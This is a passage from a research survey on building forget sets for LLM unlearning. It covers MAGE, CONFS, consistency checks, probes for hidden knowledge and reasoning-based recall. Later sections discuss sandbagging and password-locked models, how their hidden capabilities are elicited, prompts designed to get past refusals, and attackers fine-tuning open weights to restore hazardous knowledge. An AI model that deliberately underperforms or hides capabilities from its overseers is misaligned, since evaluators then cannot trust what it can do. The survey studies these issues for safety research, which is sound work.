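MAGE averages 0.53 and DirectQA 0.23, but one author is too few to tell how large the advantage is in general. MAGE missed that the parents were a florist and a game developer, which DirectQA found. The researchers attribute such gaps to facts that don't centre on an entity. A search that moves from name to name can easily miss details expressed as ordinary nouns, and much of what a private person wants removed, such as a debt or a habit, may take that form.

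Four of the seven book titles are made up, though they resemble the real ones. For example, "The Parisian Promise" is close to "Promise by the Seine". The model may have repeated the made-up titles often enough to pass the threshold, or it may have added them later, when writing the sentences that connect two items. MAGE counts mentions only while it builds the graph, so it doesn't check whether the model would repeat a detail that first appears in one of those sentences.

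This limits what can be inferred about memory from frequency of mention, which measures what a model tends to bring up in reply to a particular prompt. A model may repeat a guess because it is plausible, and it may have memorised a phone number that it never includes in a list of 5 to 10 statements. The threshold removes real but rarely stated facts along with the noise. Spelling can also affect the score. If six answers refer to a song in three different ways, twice each, and the extraction step doesn't merge them, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 for each version.

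For real people, there is no complete list of what a model knows, so the researchers compared MAGE's data with ELUDe's. The 50 most frequent entities in each set overlapped little. But the cosine similarity between the two sets' entity frequencies was 0.86, the closest match to ELUDe of any method.

That figure is weak evidence of good recall, because a few very frequent entities can dominate it. Two sets that each mention the target 100 times and 49 other entities twice each would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even if they had only the target in common out of 99 entities. If the researchers counted the target's own name, it could account for much of the agreement. ELUDe also reflects what Wikipedia contains, which may differ from what Llama-2 remembers.

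The coverage experiment, in which lower coverage weakened forgetting, has a similar problem. The researchers measured coverage as the share of MAGE's graph that was included in the forget set, so a fact that never entered the graph doesn't count as missing. The experiment shows that using more of the recovered material helps, but it doesn't measure how much else the model knows.

The graphs differed a lot between models. For Taylor Swift, the graphs from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o all included her date of birth and that she is American, but had few other items in common. Only Llama-3 regularly gave her full name, Taylor Alison Swift. The researchers conclude that each model needs its own forget set. This is plausible and consistent with the differences in how code models used outdated functions. Confirming it would also require running MAGE twice on the same model, since ten random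 answers could produce different graphs each time.

MAGE needs many more prompts for a famous person than for an obscure one. Building the graph took an average of 88.36 rounds of questioning for each RWKU target and 13.75 for each TOFU author, or about 880 and 140 answers at ten answers a round. Writing the sentences and questions takes further prompts, up to 1,600 for an RWKU target if each of the 200 walks has four links and each link needs two prompts. This is still a small job for a company that runs a language model.

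### Whether the facts have to be true

MAGE doesn't check whether the model's claims are correct. To find out if this matters, the researchers had GPT-4 label every question-answer pair in the RWKU forget set as correct or incorrect. They then made forget sets in which anywhere from none to all of the pairs were correct, and unlearned each with gradient ascent. The results barely changed, which suggests that matching what the model tends to say matters more than factual accuracy.

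This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that unlearning facts a model never learned damages it. The results may differ because MAGE's false claims came from the model itself.

The format of MAGE's questions offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the model generates a question with the wrong year, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2013. The answer is still "Taylor Swift", and unlearning acts only on the answer, so the true and false versions would change the model in almost the same way. If the answer were the year instead, unlearning the false version would lower the probability of 2013 and might leave the correct year, 2014, untouched. The result may therefore not hold for methods such as DirectQA, in which the answer contains the claim itself.

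## CONFS: asking, asking again and checking for consistency

MAGE counts how often a name recurs in the model's answers, but it doesn't test whether the model would repeat the sentences it later writes about that name. Kim and colleagues' CONFS (Confession-to-Forget-Set) instead checks for consistency at the end. The target model lists information about a person and answers follow-up questions. GPT-4o turns the results into question-answer pairs, and the target model answers each question five more times. CONFS removes a pair from the forget set if too many of the new answers contradict it.

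### What counts as memorized

Kim and colleagues call a fact memorized if the target model reproduces it when prompted and does so consistently across random samples. This definition depends only on the model's behaviour, not on whether the statement is true or which document the model learned it from. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief" for anything a model states and "knowledge" only for a belief that is true. In those terms, CONFS looks for beliefs that the model states consistently, whether or not they are knowledge.

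The definition suits unlearning, which is meant to change what a model discloses, because a model will disclose a stable false statement as readily as a true one. If a model keeps answering that a woman has a criminal record, she will want that removed whether or not she has one. A definition based on training data would also be useless in a data-blind setting, because Duan and colleagues found that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing.

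Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tests for stored facts by ranking a person's true details against made-up alternatives according to the probability the model assigns to each, using several phrasings of every prompt. The model doesn't have to state a fact, so the test could detect one that it rarely mentions, but someone has to supply the true value first. The test would also miss the false criminal record, because that wouldn't be on a list of true details.

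### One author through the algorithm

Hsiao Yun-Hwa is one of the 20 invented TOFU authors that Kim and colleagues chose as targets. They give the model only her name and prompt it for a numbered list of everything it remembers about her, including less common details. They sample five answers at a temperature of 0.7.

Suppose one line of the answers says Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Taipei, Taiwan. GPT-4o turns this into a triple of subject, relation and object: (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, birthplace, "Taipei, Taiwan"). It then splits the triple in two because the object contains both a city and a country.

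GPT-4o next decides whether each object has an attribute worth asking about. If another line names one of her books, the attribute might be the year of publication. The target model then gets a follow-up question, which Kim and colleagues call a reconfession, and answers with a year or with "UNKNOWN".

Each triple becomes one question, such as "What is the birth city of Hsiao Yun-Hwa?", with the answer "Taipei". A successful follow-up adds two more questions, one with the book as its answer and one with the year. According to the published algorithm, the original question about the book also stays in the set, so a book with a known date gets twice the weight of one without.

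The paper describes the follow-up step as recursive, but the algorithm keeps the search short by asking about at most one attribute of each object and never following up on the answer. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a search without such a limit, in which Hu and colleagues started from one engineer, Vannevar Bush, and kept prompting GPT-4o-mini about every new name in its answers. They stopped after ten levels, with 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. CONFS takes about four minutes per author on one high-end graphics processor, and the final check takes more than a third of that time.

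### How strict the consistency check is

The check comes from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, who wanted to detect made-up statements without consulting an outside source. They reasoned that a model's answers will agree if it has learned about a subject, and diverge if it is inventing. CONFS takes the answer $a$ in the forget set and five new answers $a_1,\dots,a_5$ to the same question. A small classifier gives each new answer one score for agreeing with $a$, $z_e$, and one for contradicting it, $z_c$. The probability of contradiction is

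$$P(a,a_j)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}},$$

and CONFS keeps the pair if the average over the five answers is below 0.7.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose the answer in the set is "Taipei", and the model now answers "Taipei" twice and names other cities three times. If the classifier scores each comparison as exactly 0 or 1, the average is $(0+0+1+1+1)/5=0.6$, so the pair stays. Two matching answers out of five are enough, so an answer that the model gives only one time in five would pass about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a threshold of 0.5, which requires three matches.

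A pair can also pass with vague answers, so the algorithm's test for consistency is weaker than the definition. The formula has no term for an answer that neither agrees nor contradicts, such as "She was born in a large city." If the two scores are about equal, the probability is about 0.5, and five such answers would keep the pair in the set.

The check can't remove mistakes that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. They tested a method that flags errors by how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

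For unlearning, the behavioural definition requires keeping repeated errors. These errors are also a good reason to have the target model supply the forget data. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error on some questions, and Llama3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6 per cent of them, so a forget set from another model would probably miss most of these errors.

### How much of the model's knowledge it recovers

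TOFU lets researchers measure coverage directly, because its 400 question-answer pairs about the 20 target authors are a complete record of what fine-tuning taught the model about them. Kim and colleagues compared each forget set with this record. For every pair, they searched the other set for the three most similar pairs about the same author, and GPT-4o judged whether any of them made the same claim, with both the attribute and its value matching.

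Recall is the share of the 400 learned facts that the forget set contains. Precision is the share of the forget set that matches a learned fact, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The model generates the free-recall set from one prompt for as many question-answer pairs as possible. The RWKU-style set follows Jin and colleagues' approach and contains mostly open-ended questions, such as one about an author's greatest literary influence.

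| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU's own, compared with itself | 400 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS, no follow-up or check | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| CONFS with follow-up, no check | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| Full CONFS, threshold 0.5 | 253 | 0.349 | 0.464 | 0.398 |
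| Full CONFS, threshold 0.7 | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |
| Full CONFS, threshold 0.9 | 390 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.380 |

This is the most direct measurement of coverage in the literature on self-generated forget data. Ma and colleagues' coverage score gave partial credit for similar wording, and the test of MAGE against a true profile used only one author. CONFS clearly beats the two simpler methods, but by this strict count its forget set lacks 62 per cent of what the model learned.

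Asking for a list five times and splitting the answers into single facts produced most of the recall. The follow-up questions raised recall by three percentage points, or about 12 of the 400 facts. The consistency check mainly improved precision. If the sets with and without the check came from the same run, it removed about 70 per cent of the pairs that matched nothing and 25 per cent of those that matched a learned fact.

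Recall rose slightly after the check, from 0.375 to 0.378, although removing pairs can't add facts. The two sets may come from separate random runs, since Kim and colleagues did not fix the randomness when building them. The scoring could also explain the rise, because removing a wrong pair may let a correct one into the three most similar pairs.

Kim and colleagues argue that the recall figure is too low because TOFU's answers often combine several facts, while CONFS gives each fact its own question, and the scoring requires a single question to cover the whole answer. They found that in more than half of the misses, at least one part of the answer was in the forget set. Counting partial matches, CONFS recovered at least 69 per cent of the pairs.

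Their examples suggest another problem, though. In TOFU, Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and Behrouz Rohani was born in Tehran, but the CONFS questions ask in which city Majumdar "is located" and where Rohani resides. Splitting TOFU's answers into single facts would not turn these into matches, because the questions ask about something other than birthplace. The examples also count Rohani's occupation, "author", as a recovered part, which reveals little because TOFU is a set of authors.

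### Replacing GPT-4o

GPT-4o extracts the triples, splits them, chooses the follow-up attributes and writes the questions. It is prompted to add no facts of its own, so the facts should come from the target model, but its choice of attributes still affects which questions the target model gets. Using GPT-4o also sends everything the target model generates about a person to an outside company, which weakens the privacy argument for data-blind unlearning.

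Much smaller open models did these jobs almost as well. F1 was 0.382 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.373 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 0.402 with GPT-4o. Recall was 0.374 with Qwen and 0.350 with Llama. A provider could therefore run the whole process on its own machines, though the questions would be somewhat worse. For example, the question generated with Llama about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's occupation was what she "is doing", with the answer "writing". Kim and colleagues did not report unlearning results for the Qwen and Llama question sets.

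### Results after unlearning

The table shows the average probability of the correct answer for TOFU's target authors and for the authors the model should retain. Unlike gradient ascent, gradient difference includes a retain term.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: target ↓ | Gradient ascent: retained ↑ | Gradient difference: target ↓ | Gradient difference: retained ↑ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
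| Before unlearning | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| TOFU's own | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.843 |
| Free recall | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.633 | 0.768 |
| CONFS without the check | 0.364 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.892 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.521 | 0.781 |

Under gradient ascent, CONFS removed somewhat less than TOFU's own forget set (0.372 against 0.303) but preserved far more (0.621 against 0.331). The pattern was similar under NPO. It would be surprising if CONFS, which lacks most of the learned facts, were really better than the complete record. With gradient difference, TOFU's own set was better on both counts, so much of CONFS's advantage probably comes from using unlearning methods that do nothing to limit the damage.

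The form of the answers may also contribute. TOFU's answers are mostly full sentences for both target and retained authors, whereas a CONFS answer is usually a single value. Gradient ascent on TOFU's sentences may therefore disrupt the model's ability to answer any question in full sentences.

CONFS removed more than either of the other data-blind sets under all three methods, including NPO, and preserved more. However, the sets differ in size, and Kim and colleagues don't say that they matched the number of training steps. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the model trained on the RWKU-style set trained for over 13 times as many steps as the one trained on CONFS.

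Filtering with the consistency check produced a more precise set, but that didn't always mean less damage. With gradient ascent, the check raised the retained probability from 0.589 to 0.621 and barely changed forgetting. With gradient difference, it improved forgetting but lowered the retained probability from 0.892 to 0.781.

Kim and colleagues also trained models to refuse questions about the targets. This failed with every forget set, including TOFU's own. The models stopped giving correct answers about almost everybody, and ROUGE-L for retained authors fell from 0.981 to 0.05 or less.

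Results on CLEAR, a version of TOFU that adds pictures of the invented people, provide little evidence about forget sets. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated correct answers about both target and retained people, whichever set the model unlearned. NPO, by contrast, caused too little forgetting. With CONFS, the probability of correct answers about the targets was 0.183 before unlearning and 0.186 afterwards.

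On the first ten famous people in RWKU, CONFS and the benchmark's own generated text performed almost identically. Gradient ascent lowered the score on plain questions about the target from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with RWKU's text. Most other gaps under gradient ascent and NPO were just as small, so the paper's claim that CONFS "consistently outperforms" the alternative is too strong.

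CONFS and RWKU's text produced very different results only when the model was trained to refuse. RWKU's text left the score on plain questions at 0.525, while CONFS lowered it to 0.368 but also caused some loss on questions about neighbours. CONFS trains on short factual questions like those in the test, which probably helps the refusals carry over to the test.

### The half of the forget set that the model never learned

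Even after the consistency check, Kim and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the facts in the CONFS set lie outside what the model learned from TOFU, against 68 per cent for the RWKU-style set and 91 per cent for free recall. (The precision figures imply 57, 74 and 91 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The rise in loss on retained facts followed the same order. So did the cosine similarity between the gradients of the outside facts and those of the retained facts, which was 0.28 with CONFS, 0.46 with the RWKU-style set and 0.84 with free recall.

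The main results only partly support this pattern. With gradient difference and NPO, the retained probabilities follow the predicted order. Under gradient ascent, the RWKU-style set did more damage than free recall, although less of that set lies outside the learned facts. Its much larger size could explain the greater damage.

"Outside" is also a loose category. It includes questions with a distorted relation, such as the one about where Behrouz Rohani resides, and unstable guesses that passed the check. It also includes claims that the model makes every time, which are memorized by the paper's own definition but which this analysis counts as facts the model never learned.

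Some of these claims may be educated guesses. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, gave models made-up names and found that many predictions stayed the same when they reworded the prompt. For example, a model may predict that anybody with a Korean-sounding name is a citizen of South Korea. The models they tested included Llama 2 7B, and the TOFU experiments use its chat version. That model could similarly keep placing Hsiao Yun-Hwa in Taiwan without having stored anything about her.

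A consistency check can't distinguish such a guess from a stored fact, but the difference may matter for unlearning. Saynova and colleagues found that models use different parts of the network to guess from names than to recall facts. Training a model to forget a guess could weaken a general association between names and countries, and so change its answers about many other people.

### Being false and being unknown

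CONFS drops unstable claims because making a model unlearn facts it never learned seems to damage it. *From Anchors to Supervision* appears to contradict this, since varying the share of correct pairs in MAGE's forget set from 0% to 100% barely changed the results.

The two findings can both be right, because a model can reliably produce a false statement, and a statement can be true even if the model has not learned it. In the controlled TOFU experiment, the harmful facts matched the authors' profiles, but the model had not learned them because the experimenters had kept them out of training.

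| Claims in the forget set | True? | Does the model repeat them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU facts held back from training | yes | no, as far as anyone knows |
| MAGE's incorrect pairs | no | not tested |
| Pairs that pass the CONFS check | some | usually in at least two of five samples |

This reconciliation is plausible, but MAGE's experiment can't confirm it, because nobody knows whether the model would repeat the incorrect claims. MAGE's question format, in which the answer is always the target's name, could explain the result on its own.

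CONFS is a better setting for a test because its answers are the facts themselves, such as a year or a city. On TOFU, an experimenter could sort claims about the target authors by whether they match the true profiles and by how often the model repeats them in, say, 50 samples, then unlearn equal numbers from each group for the same number of steps. If the damage depends on how familiar the model is with a claim, often-repeated false claims should do no more damage than often-repeated true ones. False claims it makes only once and true facts held back from training should both do more.

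The test would also have to account for probability. A model repeats an answer because it assigns that answer a high probability, and improbable answers produce larger gradients. The experimenter could repeat the comparison with a loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens, like the one Wang, Zhou and colleagues used. If the extra damage disappeared, a change to the loss might have the same effect as the consistency check.

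Unlearning a stable false claim could reveal the true one, so it would also be worth checking what the model answers afterward. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question they answer correctly when the prompt is more direct. If a model keeps giving 1931 as the birth year of an author born in 1956, but has also stored the correct year, making 1931 less probable could leave 1956 as the most likely answer.

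## Knowledge a model holds but does not state when asked

If a model has stored an author's correct birth year but never states it when asked, the year will be missing from any forget set made from the model's answers. Except in benchmarks such as TOFU, nobody has a complete list of what the model learned, so researchers have to estimate what the forget set is missing.

### What repeated sampling misses

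If a model states a fact with probability $p$ each time it answers a prompt, the chance that $n$ separate answers all leave it out is $(1-p)^n$.

| Chance of stating the fact in one answer | Missed in 10 answers | Missed in 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 35% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 37% |

A fact that each answer mentions with probability $p=0.001$ will probably appear at least once in 1,000 answers, but a filter that keeps only frequent answers will discard it. For RWKU, MAGE keeps an item if at least two of ten answers mention it, and this fact would pass about once in 22,000 sets of ten. Sampling more doesn't help, because at the same 20% threshold the fact would need 200 mentions in 1,000 answers and would get one on average.

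A fact can be rare in a model's output because the model seldom mentions it or because the model seldom gets it right. A model might mention someone's school in only one of a thousand biographies but name it every time it is asked directly. Asking directly solves that problem, and the fact would then pass CONFS's consistency check, which uses direct questions. But if the model names the right school in only one of a thousand replies to the direct question, no filter based on frequency can distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

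### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have stored answers that they fail to give. They measure knowledge by ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one wrong answer to a question, score all the answers, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

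The result depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of labeling a proposed answer correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. For this they use a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

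One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
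| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. Besides Gemma, it covered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two models that generated their own textbooks in Zhu and colleagues' work. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another model marked the answers. If the known correct answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. This was meant to teach the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than to recognise which questions are easy for the model.

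The probe gave the highest $K$ for every model and every type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40 per cent higher than the best external score, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Because $K$ also includes credit for partly correct rankings, the 40 per cent gap is not the share of facts that were hidden.

For forget sets, the correct answers that the model never produced matter more. On 56 per cent of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. In many of these cases the model presumably lacked the knowledge. But on 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Under slightly stricter conditions the figure was 7.2 per cent. Some of these rankings may be due to chance, especially where the model gave only a few different wrong answers.

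With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly. When sampled 1,000 times per question, they gave at least one correct answer to 44.3 per cent. But a randomly chosen sample was correct only 13.3 per cent of the time, so most of the answers in a forget set containing all the samples would be wrong.

A probe could in principle replace the consistency check, since it can favour a correct answer that the model rarely gives, but the gain would be small. Picking the most common answer was right 22.0 per cent of the time, and picking the answer the probe scored highest was right 23.7 per cent of the time. Adding the known correct answer to the list of candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 per cent. The main obstacle is therefore getting the correct answer onto the list. A probe can't do that because it only scores the answers it is given, and in a data-blind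 setting nobody has the missing answer to add.

### How much of this is really hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them false, and it answered "yes" to every one. A probe still separated true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.964, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. The model was biased towards "yes", and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The probe's advantage in AUC was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

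This explanation doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards "yes" raises the score of every proposed answer but needn't change their order, and $K$ depends only on the order. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues also included the model's own yes-or-no judgement among their external scores, and the probe still did better. Another difference is that Villuri and colleagues tested logic, where the model is given the premises and doesn't have to recall anything.

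Their other objection is harder to dismiss. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using only ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which give such a classifier less to use, but the study compares the probe with output probabilities, not with this kind of classifier.

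Other recent work also finds that activations add little to predictions of whether a model's answer will be correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an improvement of about three percentage points at most over features of the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found AUC gains of 0.002 to 0.060 over signals from the output. *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, found that on standard tests, probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that some false answers produce activations much like those of true ones.

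None of these repeats the *Inside-Out* experiment, which compares answers to the same question, but they make it risky to apply the 40 per cent figure to other models and tasks. The narrower finding, that a model can fail to give an answer in 1,000 attempts and still rank it first, seems sounder to me than the size of the average gap. However, it comes from three fairly small models and one wording of each question.

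### Other questions, and time to reason

Different wording might have brought out some of those answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They test storage by giving the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and having it supply the next detail. They test recall by asking four questions without the text, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. A fact counts as recalled only if the model gets all four questions right more than half the time.

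In a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed the recall test on 25 to 33 per cent. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones but much less likely to be recalled, often by more than 25 percentage points. Facts about a private person are likely to be rare, so a model asked to generate forget data for her unlearning request may leave out facts it has stored.

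The recall figures probably overstate how much a forget set would miss. A model fails the test if it names the club when asked about Oasis but does not name the band when asked about the club, even though a prompt about Oasis could still bring out the fact. The storage test cannot find unknown facts, because the engineer would need the text that contains them.

Letting a model reason before it answers can bring out such knowledge without any outside text. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, taking up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning produced correct answers that repeated sampling without it had missed, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions with at least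 one correct answer. Most of the questions were simple and needed no chain of logic.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. When they switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, it recovered most of the improvement.

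MAGE and CONFS may benefit from a similar effect when they ask about names and details from earlier answers. Their main experiments used models without a reasoning mode, so both methods are worth trying on models that have one. The extra answers would need checking, though, because reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Telling a model that already reasons to think step by step also adds little; in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it raised one model's recall by just over one percentage point.

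### When the model refuses

A safety-trained model may refuse to state knowledge it holds. This is a problem for self-generated forget data because the withheld knowledge is often what someone wants removed.

The evidence that refusals have spoiled forget sets is indirect. Refusal could explain why the biosecurity textbook that Llama 3 wrote for Zhu and colleagues worked badly, and why Xu and colleagues got better text from the same model with a method that included prompts designed to get past refusals. But Xu and colleagues tested the method without those prompts on Harry Potter, where refusal is much less likely to be the obstacle. Repeating that test on biosecurity and counting the refusals would settle the matter.

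Refusal isn't a problem with every model. *SoSBench* (2025), which tests models on hazardous science prompts, found that Zephyr-7B broke the safety policy in about 90 per cent of its answers. Li and colleagues demonstrated RMU on Zephyr-7B, which derives from Mistral-7B. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B also wrote a good biosecurity textbook for Zhu and colleagues, which is consistent with the refusal explanation but doesn't prove it.

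Some researchers avoid the problem by not asking for dangerous instructions. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the names of things from collections of harmful requests and builds its forget set from descriptive statements about them. A model will probably describe a hazardous substance more readily than it will explain how to make it. But the resulting text may leave out practical details, much as the GPT-4o-mini textbook filled space with biosecurity policy. A developer could instead generate the forget set with an earlier version of the model, saved before safety training.

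Refusals in the forget set could also do harm, because gradient ascent on "I can't help with that" would teach the model to refuse less often. A relevance filter should catch most of them, but a filter that keeps high-probability answers might not, because stock refusals are very predictable.

### Models trained to withhold a capability

Researchers also train models to hide abilities in order to test methods for revealing them. A password-locked model, for instance, gives poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. The term for such deliberate underperformance is sandbagging.

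Neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably restores the capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four locked versions of Mistral, two with a password lock and two with a lock based on circuit breaking, the technique behind the RR unlearning method. The table shows accuracy with the better of two ordinary prompting methods and the better of two kinds of fine-tuning.

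| Locked model | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, password | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, password | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Base model, circuit breaking | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| Instruction-tuned model, circuit breaking | 28.1% | 34.0% |

Prompting did better on three of the four models, but neither prompting method was consistently better than the other. The fine-tuning results also varied between runs by about 11 points in either direction for three of the four models.

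*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes, however, that in earlier work on writing code, only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability. The paper's own method, which changes the model's activations, matched fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models. On models that other researchers had locked, it recovered 94 and 99 per cent of the missing performance for two versions of Mistral but only 44 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

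These are artificial cases, and there is no reason to assume that ordinary models' knowledge is this hard to elicit by prompting. But they show how self-generated forget data could fail unnoticed. In the code experiments, the locked models learned to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing. Prompting such a model without the password would produce a forget set of programs like the weaker model's, and unlearning those might leave the locked model's full ability untouched. Fine-tuning the model first could help, but it usually requires examples of good answers, so the method would no longer be data-blind.

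### Whether unstated knowledge needs removing

A person who asks for a fact to be removed, such as her address, may gain little if the model never states it, because her main concern is usually that the model will tell somebody. Kim and colleagues also define the problem in terms of disclosure, counting a fact as memorized only if the model reproduces it consistently. Searching for deeply hidden facts also draws more guesses from the model, and unlearning guesses can damage other knowledge.

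Even a correct answer that a model occasionally gives may reveal little. If the model gives a thousand different addresses for a woman and one is right, a stranger can't tell which. I think this argument works well for facts that the model seldom gets right, but less well for facts that it seldom mentions but states correctly when it does. With $p=0.001$, a million relevant answers would disclose such a fact about a thousand times, and a more direct question could elicit it immediately. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues also warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

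A model can also use knowledge without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to keep secrets and then tested whether the secrets affected other tasks. One model, which had a secret word, was asked to give hints about any word it liked. The models did about as well on these tasks as models given the secret in their prompt. Similarly, a model that helps screen job applicants could be influenced by something it had learned about one of them, even if it never mentioned it.

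The case for leaving unstated knowledge in a model is much weaker when the knowledge is hazardous, because an attacker may be able to check answers, which a stranger looking for an address usually can't. Someone who wants a program that exploits a security flaw can run each attempt and keep the one that works, so a success rate of one in a thousand may be enough. Checking is much harder in biology, where it may take a laboratory.

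Anyone who can download a model's weights can sample from it without limits or misuse monitoring, and can fine-tune it until answers that were very unlikely become common. The original model's replies to ordinary prompts are therefore a poor guide to what it could be made to say. Hazardous knowledge also includes methods and procedures, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work because CONFS handles facts about people and other entities.

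Developers therefore need tests that don't depend on what the model produced when asked. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes checking for hazardous knowledge with questions held back from the unlearning data. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognise an answer they fail to produce, so multiple-choice questions are useful for this. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* adds a harder test, in which the researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on a random 20 per cent of the forget set and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

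## Whether forgetting the generated text removes the knowledge

Unlearning may fail to remove facts about a person even when the forget set contains every fact the model has learned about them. It makes particular sentences improbable, but the model may still give the same information in other words or in answer to a different question. This is a separate problem from facts omitted from the forget set, where forgetting one fact fails to remove another.

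### Asking the question another way

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to check whether forgetting carries over to other questions about the same fact. They compared 13 unlearning methods on two models. For TOFU and a set of questions about Harry Potter, they reworded the questions in the forget set. For a third dataset, ZsRE, they used harder variations. Suppose a model has unlearned that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles:

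| Variation | Test question |
| --- | --- |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? |
| One step further | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? |

In one example, a model wrongly said after unlearning that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for travelogues. It still gave the correct answer, French literature, when the question was reworded slightly.

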